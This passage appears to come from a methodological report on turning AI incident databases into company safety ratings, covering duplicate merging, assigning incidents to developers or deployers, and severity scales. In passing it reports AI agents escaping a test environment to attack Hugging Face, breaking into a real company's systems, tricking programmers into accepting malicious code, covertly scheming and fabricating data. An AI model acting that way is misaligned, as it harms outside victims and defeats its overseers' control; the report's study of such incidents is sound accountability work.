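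The researchers filtered AIM for American incidents in 2025 that involved chatbots or generated content and resulted in death, injury or psychological harm, and found 77 matches. Most were reports of actual self-harm, reports of the lawsuits that followed, or composite entries about how chatbots tend to respond to suicidal users. After removing the composites and duplicates, the researchers had three individual cases left. They counted four harms in these cases, presumably because one was a murder-suicide.

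AIID gave only 12 matches for the same year, and they were of three kinds:

- six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts;
- three reports of safety tests, in which testers had got chatbots to give harmful answers;
- three composite entries, based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

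The script also estimated how many instances of harm each entry described. The total for the 12 entries was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from the OpenAI statement and the assessment of chatbot characters.

The study does not break these figures down by company. To see how they could affect a rating, suppose that every case involved the same developer, which had ten other incidents in 2025.

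| Figure used for self-harm | Added to the record | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matches | 77 | 87 |
| AIM, individual cases | 3 | 13 |
| AIID, all matches | 12 | 22 |
| AIID, individual cases | 6 | 16 |
| AIID, estimated harm count | 10,014 to 110,025 | 10,024 to 110,035 |

Self-harm would make up almost nine-tenths of the developer's record if AIM's raw matches were counted, but under a quarter if AIM's individual cases were counted. Using the estimated harm count would make the other ten incidents irrelevant.

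The harm count is also misleading because OpenAI's statement was about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, not how many of them ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage. OpenAI published the figure voluntarily, and Google had released no such figure for Gemini as of May 2026. A rater who used the harm count would therefore add thousands of cases to OpenAI's record and none to Google's, only because OpenAI had been open about the problem. Composite entries like this belong in the notes to a company's record, where a reviewer can read them, and not in any total.

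The three safety tests should also be removed. Atherton and McGregor's current guide normally excludes failures that occur only in testing, and counting them would make a company whose products outsiders often test look worse than one whose products they ignore.

AIM started with more than six times as many matches as AIID and ended with half as many cases. The number of search results is therefore a poor guide to how well a database covers a subject. The study doesn't state how many of AIM's three cases are also among AIID's six, so the two databases together could contain six to nine distinct cases. A rater would have to compare the victims, dates and places to find out.

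Cleaning also changes the trend. AIM's matches rose nearly tenfold, from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but the individual cases rose only from one to three. In AIID, matches rose from two to 12 and individual cases from two to six. Both databases show a threefold rise after cleaning, though with numbers this small the agreement may well be chance. The script reports no trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and AIID had only two for 2024. Raters would do well to apply the same rule to individual companies after removing duplicates, since most companies will have very few cases of any one kind.

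### How far software can do the work

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could take over one of the AIID editors' tasks, finding the existing incident that a new report belongs to. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from AIID's backup of 28 October 2024. They trained their models on three-quarters of the data and kept 475 reports for the final test.

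For each test report, the software combined the title and full text, turned both into a single embedding, and ranked all the incidents by how similar their titles and descriptions were to the report. The best model placed the right incident among its first three suggestions 98.2% of the time. The figure was 77.2% when it used titles alone, and 58.4% for a standard method that only matches words. Russo and colleagues don't report how often the first suggestion was right, but their other ranking scores imply about 95%. As they trained the model on more reports, added in date order over five steps, its top-three accuracy rose unevenly from 92.1% to 95.3%.

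These are good results for a search tool, and such a tool could save a rater with several hundred articles to sort a lot of time. But every report in the test already belonged to an incident in the database, so the test didn't measure whether the software could recognise a new event. The software always ranks an existing incident first, even when none matches. A rater who always accepted the first suggestion would attach every new event to an old incident and never add a new one to the company's record.

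In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of sorting reports into events without a list of known events. Their model compares two news reports at a time and predicts whether they describe the same incident. In their test, it found 82.2% of the pairs that described the same incident, but only 50.6% of the pairs it matched were correct.

The size of the groups depends on the rule for combining matched pairs. Under a permissive rule, if report A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, they got a single group of more than 260,000 reports, apparently nearly all of their collection of 264,776. They switched to a strict rule, under which a report joins a group only if it matches every report already there, and the largest group fell to 151 reports.

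The strict rule has the opposite problem: it splits some incidents into several groups. On test data with 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups, or 1.36 for each real incident. At that rate, a company with 25 real incidents would appear to have 34. This is much better than one giant incident, and a person can correct it by reading each company's groups, but the uncorrected counts are too inaccurate to publish.

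*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects social media posts about AI systems that appear to have schemed, meaning that they covertly worked against what people wanted from them. To remove duplicates, it groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that involve the same product and the same type of action (such as Claude deleting data) within 60 days, if their texts are similar enough. Finally, the researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the method can both miss duplicates and merge separate incidents. Merging separate incidents is a particular worry for a company rating, because the more customers a product has, the more likely it is that two of them will suffer the same failure within 60 days. The rule could therefore hide some incidents involving the most popular products.

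### A merging rule for several databases

Pooling databases without merging records of the same incident is simple, but the resulting total means very little. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM to study how organisations respond to incidents. They left in duplicates between databases and state that one incident can contribute more than one record. That may be tolerable for describing types of response, but the total of 9,705 records is not a count of incidents.

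Allmendinger and colleagues did merge the same three sources. They first checked whether each AIM record described harm that an AI system had contributed to, then merged duplicate AIM records into the matching AIID or AIAAIC incidents. This left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from AIM alone. AIM had already listed 9,218 incidents, not counting hazards, when Mengesha and colleagues looked earlier in the year. If Allmendinger and colleagues started from the full list, their checks and merging removed at least a third of it.

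Their instructions to the language model that grouped the records are a good basis for a rater's own rule. The model had to join records of the same occurrence, records of one continuous episode involving the same system and actor, and records of a response to either. It had to keep apart separate occurrences of the same kind, general articles about a trend, and similar harm by different actors. When unsure, it had to leave records apart because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

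Leaving doubtful records apart is less harmless in a rating, because the leftover duplicates will mostly belong to the companies with the most coverage. A rater can deal with this by giving two totals. Combined with AIID's rules and the strict grouping of Zhang and colleagues, that gives the following procedure:

1. Set aside hazards, safety tests and composite entries, and keep them in a separate list.
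2. Look for records that share an article, a court case, or a named victim and date. These are the strongest candidates for merging.
3. Compare the remaining records by who suffered the harm, when and where it happened, and which system was involved. Merge them if they describe the same occurrence, the same continuous episode or a response to it.
4. Before adding a record to a group, compare it with every record already there.
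5. Attach lawsuits, settlements and official findings to the harm they concern, even if they came years later.
6. If a campaign and its parts both have entries, count only one level.
7. Where doubt remains, keep the records apart, mark them, and publish the company's total both with and without the doubtful merges.

Each line in the finished record should list the number or title of every entry merged into it, so that others can check the decision.

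Under this rule, three entries about the Hugging Face attack become one line in OpenAI's record. AIM has one entry about OpenAI's agent attacking Hugging Face and another about OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face "and other platforms", and AIID has the third. The rater combines them because all three describe the same company's system escaping from the same testing environment. The other platforms are listed on that line as further victims. If one of them turned out to have suffered a separate, well-documented breach, the rater could list the breaches individually instead, but would then have to remove the line for the whole attack.

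### Signs of too little or too much merging

Under-merging, which leaves one event on several lines, is the more common fault in data from AIM. The clearest sign is two lines that cite the same article or name the same victim. Another is a series of entries with similar summaries, a few weeks or months apart, whose dates match steps in a court case. It also helps to compare companies' ratios of raw entries to merged incidents. If one company's ratio is much higher than the others', either its incidents got more coverage or someone merged its records more thoroughly, and a second person should check which.

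Over-merging is harder to see because the lost incidents no longer appear separately in the record. A group that contains different victims, towns or dates of harm deserves a second look, and so does one that combines two AIID numbers, since an editor has already judged those to be separate events. Zhang and colleagues note that even fairly large incidents in AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40 or 50 reports, so a much bigger group is either a very famous incident or a merging error.

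A single database entry about lawsuits can cover several incidents. The Future of Life Institute's incident sheet lists five settled lawsuits against Google over Character.AI's chatbots. A news story about the settlements may produce only one AIM entry, but if each lawsuit concerns a different young person, the story is a later report on five separate cases, and merging them because they share an article would drop four from the record.

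A plausible total is weak evidence that duplicates were merged correctly, because wrongly splitting incidents and wrongly combining them can offset each other in the count. If a record splits one incident into three and combines three others into one, its total is still correct. The only real check is to sort part of the record by hand. For a company with 60 entries, one person could sort 20 of them into incidents without seeing the existing groups, then compare the results. If the two versions disagree on more than one or two incidents, the rater should probably redo the whole record before grading the company on it.

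## Deciding which company an incident belongs to

Once each event has its own line, a rater has to decide which company it counts against. This is easy when one firm trains the model, builds the product and runs the service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It is harder when another firm builds the model into its product or when criminals use the model, and in many incidents nobody has publicly identified the developer. The fairest rule is probably to record every company's role but count an incident against a company only if it controlled a safeguard that failed.

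People mean several things by "responsible". In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and Morgan (2025) warn that arguments about where responsibility lies can go wrong if nobody has settled what the word means. A court may want to know who must pay, while an engineer may want to know which component failed. A safety grade is about how carefully a company behaves, so a rater mainly needs to know what the company could have done to prevent the harm.

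### How the databases name companies

AIID has three fields for this purpose, which Atherton and McGregor define as follows:

- The developer is whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology.
- The deployer is whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the setting where the event happened.
- Implicated systems are the products, models and kinds of system involved.

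*Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* (Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, 2025) says that editors fill in these fields by hand from news articles. An editorial note on that post adds that AIID usually has no "ground truth" to check the articles against. Atherton and McGregor caution that developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may share responsibility with an implicated system. A company may also have a high incident count simply because it sells many products.

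AIID uses the word "deployer" more broadly than usual, to include users and attackers. The EU's AI Act doesn't count people who use an AI system privately. Allmendinger and colleagues followed the Act and assigned the roles themselves instead of relying on the databases' labels. In one incident they describe, AIID listed as deployers both Meta and the hackers who had exploited its AI system. If a rater divided that incident equally among the listed deployers, the hackers' involvement would halve Meta's share.

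Under AIID's rules, editors should list a social network that merely carries a deceptive campaign as an implicated system, and as a deployer only if it operated the AI itself. Meta's record could therefore change a great deal depending on how editors classify Facebook in incidents involving deepfake scam advertisements.

AIID also lists parent companies and subsidiaries separately, so raters have to decide which names to count together. Allmendinger and colleagues link an incident to a company if it owned the brand or subsidiary at the time. Of the companies they compare, only Alphabet, Google's parent, has more incidents than OpenAI by this method. But Alphabet also owns the robotaxi firm Waymo, and a rater grading Google DeepMind would probably not want to include a Waymo collision. It makes sense to publish the list of names counted for each company, with dates of ownership.

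The OECD's reporting framework has a single optional text field for organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. If a report names two companies there, readers can't tell which built the system and which used it. The framework is more precise about causes. Perset and colleagues distinguish errors by developers, operators and users.

Allmendinger and colleagues also measured how consistently two language models assigned roles in the same incidents. They used Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers (the study's word for developers) and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, so deployers are evidently harder to identify. Both models were versions of Anthropic's Claude and may share some mistakes. A rater who uses this method to grade Anthropic should have a person, or another company's model,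 check the results.

### Entries with no known developer

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes AIID's core fields as "reliably populated in nearly all records", but a field containing the word "Unknown" is also populated, so this doesn't show how often the developer is known. The best published figure is still the MIT AI Risk Initiative's undated finding that almost half of incidents have no known developer, since neither the text of its current tracker page nor the tracker's pilot study gives a newer one.

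Even a rating of several dozen companies would leave out most incidents in the database. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) started with 1,130 AIID incidents up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them, or 28%, to the 47 AI vendors it studied. The rest include incidents involving other known companies and incidents where the company is unknown.

The deployer of a system is easier to identify than its developer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted 962 AIID incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known. Both were unknown in 9.4% of them. If the MIT figure is roughly right for these incidents, the deployer is known in about four-fifths of the cases where the developer is not.

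The gaps also probably make companies that build image and voice generators look safer in these records than they are, relative to companies that make chatbots. About 80% of the incidents in which both parties were unknown involved deepfakes, which people can share anonymously without saying what tool they used. But someone harmed by a chatbot usually knows which chatbot it was.

In October 2026, AIID introduced a rule against routine "Unknown" tags, which makes comparisons over time harder. When nobody knows the developer's name, Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to enter a class, such as "generative AI developers", or to leave the name out. They also give high priority to cleaning up old tags, so figures for past years will change too.

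Suppose that 45 of every 100 entries have no known developer, both before and after the change. Editors replace the "unknown" tag with a class on 30 of the later entries and delete it from the other 15. A search for "unknown" would show a fall from 45% to zero, although nobody had identified any more companies.

The old tags were not uniform either. AIID has had separate pages for *Unknown*, *Unknown AI developers*, *Unknown generative AI developer* and *Unknown large language model developer*, and a count based on one would miss the rest. A class tag also doesn't always mean that the company is unknown. AIID's *AI agent system developers* page includes Incident 1627, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security test.

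A better method is to sort entries into three groups: those that name a developer, those that give only a class, and those with an empty or "unknown" field. Sorting dated copies from before and after October 2026 this way would show whether editors are really identifying more companies.

### Models inside other companies' products

Philosopher AI was a text generator that Murat Ayfer built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In September 2020, an anonymous person allegedly used it to write Reddit posts that ranged from harmless stories to conspiracy theories. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 120 and tags both OpenAI and Ayfer as developers and an unknown party as deployer. Both developer tags are reasonable, but the two developers could have prevented different things. OpenAI could train the model to avoid certain content and choose who could build on it. Ayfer was presumably better placed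 to notice one user generating a stream of posts.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates such contributions into system factors, which stay the same wherever an agent is used, and contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. System factors include training data, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the code that connects the model to its tools. A firm that builds on someone else's model often writes the prompt and the code itself. In May 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt made the chatbot bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI made both the model and the product, so the incident is easy to attribute. If a customer had written the prompt, most of the blame would belong to the customer.

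Claude's alleged role in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a far more serious case. Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, an intelligence and targeting system that the US military uses. Anthropic developed Claude, the data-analysis company Palantir supplied Maven, and the military deployed it. Those who blame Claude point to Maven's use in the campaign against Iran, but according to press reports, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data.

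Both accounts could be partly true, for example if Claude passed on old data without flagging it. But if officers would have chosen the same target from the same data without Claude, the strike fails AIID's but-for test and shouldn't count against Anthropic. A rater can't decide this just from knowing that the military had Claude available during the campaign. They would need to know what Claude produced for this target and who checked it, and the military is unlikely to publish either.

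### Firms that funded or licensed the maker

Google has commercial as well as technical ties to Character.AI. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google, and in August 2024 Google hired them back and paid to license their company's technology. Families who sued over harm to their children argued that Google had helped create the technology and shared responsibility for it. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models.

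In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one family's claims against Google proceed. The judge ruled only that Google could be liable if the allegations were true. Because these cases were settled, no court will decide between the two accounts.

The ownership test that Allmendinger and colleagues use would not link Google to these incidents, because Google licensed Character.AI's technology without owning the company. AIID's wider definition of a developer covers anyone who "supplied" the technology, so it could include Google if the families were right. Funding alone seems a poor reason to count an incident against a firm, since an investor may have no say over a product's safeguards. It would be different if the investor could appoint managers, approve releases or shut the service down.

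The AI Safety Index lists the lawsuits under Google and does not grade Character.AI. A stricter rule would leave these deaths and injuries out of every company's grade, but the way to fix that is to grade Character.AI. Google's entry should describe the connection as alleged.

### Criminal misuse and altered models

Incident 706 concerns scammers who impersonated small businesses by copying their videos, logos and social media posts. The AI Incident Database tags the scammers as deployer and both OpenAI and "Unknown AI developers" as developer. The entry's summary mentions no OpenAI product. Its single report may mention one, and the double tag could then mean that the scammers used OpenAI's tools along with others. The OpenAI tag could also be an editor's guess. Atherton and McGregor now forbid editors to infer a developer from a system's visual style or general popularity. The incident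 shouldn't affect OpenAI's grade until a rater has found OpenAI's name in the report.

Proof that criminals used a company's model doesn't show that the company did anything wrong. Fraud is hard to detect from a request for a polite sales email, for instance. The case against the company is much stronger if the model fulfilled an obviously criminal request, or if staff saw the abuse and left the account open. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the shooter's guilt doesn't excuse OpenAI's decision not to alert the police when its own staff had recommended doing so.

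Incidents involving open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to assign. After release, the developer can't ban a user or see what people ask, and others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Some people hold whoever removed the safeguards responsible, as with any tampered product, while others hold the developer responsible because it chose to release the model knowing that people could do this.

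Both arguments have some merit, and a practical test is whether the original model would have done the same thing. If so, the alteration is irrelevant and the incident should count against the developer. If someone had to remove a working safeguard first, it seems fairer to list the incident in the developer's notes and use another part of the rating to judge the decision to release the model. The AI Safety Index already has an indicator for protection against this kind of retraining.

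Raters will rarely get this far, because reports of such misuse seldom name the original model. In Incident 784, about criminals who use "nudifying" tools to extort children, AIID lists the developers only as "Unknown AI developers" and "Deepfake creators". A company that runs its models on its own servers can search its logs and publish what it finds, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign. Its misuse cases are therefore easier to attribute than those of a company that gives its models away, so a longer list of named cases is weak evidence of worse safeguards.

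### Several models in one event

Some products use models from several companies and pick whichever seems suitable for each request. If a news report names only the product, a rater can't tell which model produced the harmful answer. Counting the incident against every possible supplier would penalise companies whose models played no part. The rater can record the product's maker straight away but should leave the model developer field blank until there is a log or statement showing which company it was.

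When an incident involves more than one company, each company's share is sometimes known. In Incident 1633, the AI Incident Database describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet during security tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly accounted for 17 of them, many involving attempts to trick real programmers into accepting malicious code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model, presumably accounted for the remaining two. Naming both companies in one entry hides this large difference. AISI reportedly contained the activity, and nobody identified any resulting harm.

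### Comparing the rules

A rater could count an incident against a company in at least five ways. The table shows how each applies to the cases above, using AIID's tags as given where they exist. It counts Anthropic, Palantir and the military as three parties in the Minab case, and the two developers and AISI as three in Incident 1633.

| Case and company graded | Charge developers | Charge deployers | Charge both in full | Split equally | Charge by control |
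|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI lawsuits: Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, unless Google could change the safeguards |
| Minab strike: Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | Undecided |
| Incident 706: OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 on present evidence |
| Philosopher AI posts: OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | Probably 0 |
| Incident 1633: Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Incident 1633: OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

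OpenAI's three cases count as three incidents if each is assigned to the developer, none if each is assigned to the deployer, and one if each is split. The control rule also gives one, but it counts a single event in which OpenAI's model misbehaved, while splitting adds up a third of each of three very different events.

Assigning incidents to the model's developer is simple and suits a rating of developers, but it holds the developer responsible for every crime committed with its model and every customer's carelessness. Assigning them to the deployer instead clears model developers of almost everything that happens outside their own apps.

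Allmendinger and colleagues use a variation when they report results by company. They divide each incident equally among its deployers, or among its developers if no deployer is identified. With AIID's labels, OpenAI would be assigned half of the Philosopher AI incident because nobody knows who wrote the posts. If a journalist identified the writer, OpenAI would be assigned none of it, even though its conduct would be the same.

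Their study also leaves out suppliers of components, such as a general-purpose model inside another firm's product. Including these suppliers didn't change the results, but the study was about whether companies had warned investors of a risk. Leaving them out matters more in a safety rating, because they are often the companies being rated.

Counting an incident in full against both companies works well for building a list, because it records every company's involvement. But the companies' totals will then add up to more than the number of incidents, and a minor supplier will look as culpable as the firm that ran the service. Splitting each incident equally corrects the totals but makes each company's share depend on how many others an editor tagged. In Incident 706, the extra tag for unknown developers cuts OpenAI's share from a half to a third. An equal split also makes a death count for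 less against a negligent company when two other firms were involved, which it shouldn't.

Charging by control comes closest to measuring how carefully a company behaves. It could work like this:

1. Write down the harm and the measures that would probably have prevented it.
2. List the companies that could have taken each measure at the time, including any that chose not to build the safeguard.
3. Charge the incident in full to every company on the list whose safeguard failed or was missing, and state which safeguard it was.
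4. If the evidence doesn't show who could have acted, mark the incident undecided and give the company's total with and without it.

The second step matters because a company could otherwise avoid blame by leaving all the safeguards to its customers. Incident 1633 counts against both developers because they trained the models that took the unsanctioned actions. It would also count against AISI, which ran the tests, if AISI's restrictions on internet access had failed.

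The main objection to this rule is that it needs evidence the public seldom has. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and they note that existing databases usually lack such sensitive material. News reports are a poor substitute. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched the reports on 480 AIID incidents for signs of accountability structures and found none in 91.5% of the incidents. They relied partly on keywords, so the result reflects what the reports mention more than what companies had in place. Many incidents will therefore stay undecided, but leaving them undecided is better than producing a precise total from whichever names an editor happened to enter.

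### How strong the link is

Before applying any of these rules, a rater should check how well the evidence connects the model to the event. Four levels are probably enough:

| Level | Evidence that the model was involved | Use in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The developer's admission, an official finding, or logs examined by an investigator | Count |
| Documented | Transcripts, police records or similar material that names the model and that independent reporters have seen | Count |
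| Alleged | One party's claim, such as a lawsuit or a victim's account | List separately |
| Inferred | A tag without support in the reports, the style of an output, or a product's popularity | Leave out |

OpenAI's link to the Medicare intrusion is confirmed because OpenAI notified the Australian government. The developer's link to Incident 1633 is also confirmed if the account came from AISI, which ran the tests and would know which model did what. Claude's part in the Minab strike is alleged, and OpenAI's part in Incident 706 is inferred unless the report says otherwise. When a connection has several steps, the label for the whole connection should match its weakest step. Nobody disputes that Character.AI made its chatbots, but Google's role in making them is still alleged.

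Identifying the model that acted doesn't establish why it acted. For a set of incidents involving AI agents, *Deviant Machines* (2026) separately rates confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and confidence in the causal explanation. An OpenAI case involving a leaked access key and fabricated data scores high on the first and low on the second. A coercive blog post by an agent with an unknown operator scores low on both, and the only source is the victim's account. *Deviant Machines* notes that "attribution never changed; only the causal explanation did". A rater can therefore often settle early which company's model was involved, but should expect to revise the judgement about which safeguard failed.

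Most of the high ratings in that set are based on the developers' own reports. Using evidence levels can therefore also penalise developers for being open, because when a developer admits to an incident, it moves from "alleged" to "confirmed". Raters can reduce this unfairness by showing alleged incidents next to confirmed ones and giving credit for disclosure elsewhere in the grade.

### Who answers for the harm

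Richards and colleagues found that the responsible company seldom comes forward. In 2023, AIID's editors began tagging responses to incidents, which were meant to be official public statements by the developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but about 97% of the reports didn't meet that definition, leaving five that did. The rest were mostly remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, or reactions by victims, legislators and others who had not caused the harm.

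Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. Incidents where one organisation was both developer and deployer made up almost 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where the developer and deployer were both unknown made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a tagged response. These were mainly deepfake cases, in which people other than the culprits responded. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the responses came from parents, the school, the police and politicians.

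Richards and colleagues found no responses in the cases where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. When companies did comment on shared responsibility, they often blamed someone else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running articles by invented AI authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. The developer of a sepsis prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than advertised pointed out that customers could adjust it. Either explanation could be correct, but each company had an obvious interest in the one it gave.

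The victim's status may also affect how a company responds. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post. When a later incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative, and with so few responses the pattern could easily be due to chance. Editors also tagged responses inconsistently, so a company with no tagged response may still have made a statement.

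It makes sense for a rater to write to each company involved and ask which safeguards it controlled and what it changed afterwards. The answers belong in the case file next to the victims' account, with a note of any company that didn't reply.

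## Rating how serious each incident was

Even when a rater has listed each incident once and assigned it to the right company, a simple count gives a made-up court citation the same weight as a death. To weigh them differently, the rater needs a severity scale. At least four exist for AI incidents, and they can produce very different ratings for the same event. Experts using the same scale also disagree a lot, so it makes sense to have two people rate each incident separately and to publish the range of their ratings.

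### Four ways of grading harm

The OECD's scheme has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of rights;
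- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Psychological harm counts as harm to health.

These definitions mostly explain "serious" by repeating the word. Perset and Aranda call seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave each country to define it. The scheme also combines whether harm happened with how bad it was. If it is treated as a single scale, a near miss that could have killed hundreds of people ranks below an incident in which someone lost $50. It is more useful as two short scales, one for potential harm and one for actual harm.

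AIM's severity field is cruder. Perset and colleagues describe it as "mostly related to physical harm", with hazard, injury and death among its values. None of these suits a fraud or a leak of private messages. AIM's separate "incident" label covers too wide a range to help much. The OECD gave that label to a Tesla Cybercab ride in which the car ran red lights and braked for obstacles that weren't there, partly because the passenger's fear and worry counted as psychological harm. It gave the same label to the events described in its *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), where the harm included hospital admissions.

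The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote a harm taxonomy that annotators have applied to part of AIID. It separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. According to CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, data on tangible harm is more consistent and easier to analyse. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute classifies invasion of privacy and psychological harm as intangible. The taxonomy also distinguishes harm that happened from near misses and issues, but that distinction doesn't measure how severe the harm was.

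An older version of the CSET taxonomy graded severity from negligible to critical, with an extra option for unclear cases. The AI Incident Database defines critical harm as either many people being killed or almost killed, or financial, property, social or political interests being seriously disrupted, or nearly so, on a national or global scale. A narrowly avoided catastrophe could therefore get the highest rating, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard.

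Neither version covers enough of AIID to compare companies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) reports 214 incidents with CSET classifications when the database held just over 750. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) adds that CSET did not choose its original sample at random. A company with no severe incidents in the CSET data may have had few incidents in the sample.

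The MIT tracker's scale has the widest coverage because a language model applies it to every incident the tracker takes from AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the first version, which was built from CSET's work. It covered ten types of harm: physical injury or death, lost money, damage to property, damage to infrastructure, damage to the environment, invasion of privacy, violations of human or civil rights, unequal treatment, toxic or malicious content, and harm to democratic norms.

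Each type has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius does not claim that levels are equivalent across types, so a 3 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Adding an incident's ten scores together would treat them as equally bad.

The scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers 13 types of harm, including psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

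### Two incidents under all four schemes

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They used harm categories from MIT's taxonomy and a five-level severity scale. The paper is useful here because it scores both a psychological harm and a data breach.

The psychological harm case is AIID's Incident 1253, which covers OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, and reports of hospital admissions and deaths. The entry is a composite, but it is a good test of the scales.

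In the data breach, Incident 1364, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to a service.

The table gives the scores by Gomez and colleagues in the last row. The other rows apply the published definitions.

| Scheme | Incident 1253: psychological harm | Incident 1364: data breach |
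|---|---|---|
| OECD levels | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed to the deaths or hospital admissions | Incident if the exposure itself violated privacy rights; otherwise a hazard or serious hazard |
| AIM severity | Death or injury | Hazard, since nobody was hurt |
| CSET taxonomy | Intangible for distress, tangible for deaths and injuries | Intangible |
| Five-level MIT categories | 3 in several categories | 2 to 3 for actual harm, 4 to 5 if someone had exploited it |

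The psychological harm rates as clearly more serious than the data breach on both the OECD levels and AIM's severity field. The two are close on the five-level scale, where the data breach rates as more serious if potential harm counts. CSET's taxonomy ranks them only if the rater accepts that the chatbot caused the deaths.

Incident 1253's score of 3 is surprisingly low for an entry that mentions deaths. A rater comparing two companies would also have to choose whether to score the data breach by its actual or potential harm, and this choice alone changes Moltbook's score by about two levels. Publishing both scores separately avoids the choice.

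### The MIT pilot of June 2026

Staff at the MIT AI Risk Repository picked ten incidents from AIID to compare language models with human reviewers. They chose one from each of the seven risk domains in MIT's taxonomy and one more from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and could not use outside knowledge.

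The reviewers classified each incident by harm severity, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, risk domain and subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating. The staff compared eight models' ratings with these labels: four versions of Claude (Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

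The human baseline in the next table is the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion.

| Classification | Ratings compared | Models against the human baseline, original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models matched or beat it |
| EU risk level | 10 | Much worse; four models did worse than chance |
| Cause | 30 | All eight beat it comfortably |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most were about level |
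| Risk subdomain | 10 | The best models fell short by about one incident |

Because the models did so badly on the EU risk level, the staff asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With the five clarifications it proposed, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every classification.

The staff also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent at 69%. Haiku was still one of the three models that beat the severity baseline by the widest margins, even though it often changed its answer, which suggests that the baseline was easy to beat.

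### How the agreement statistic works

For severity and EU risk level, the pilot measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This is a version of the kappa that Allmendinger and colleagues used for company roles, adapted for categories that have an order. A disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts for much more than one between levels 2 and 3. The formula is:

κ = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

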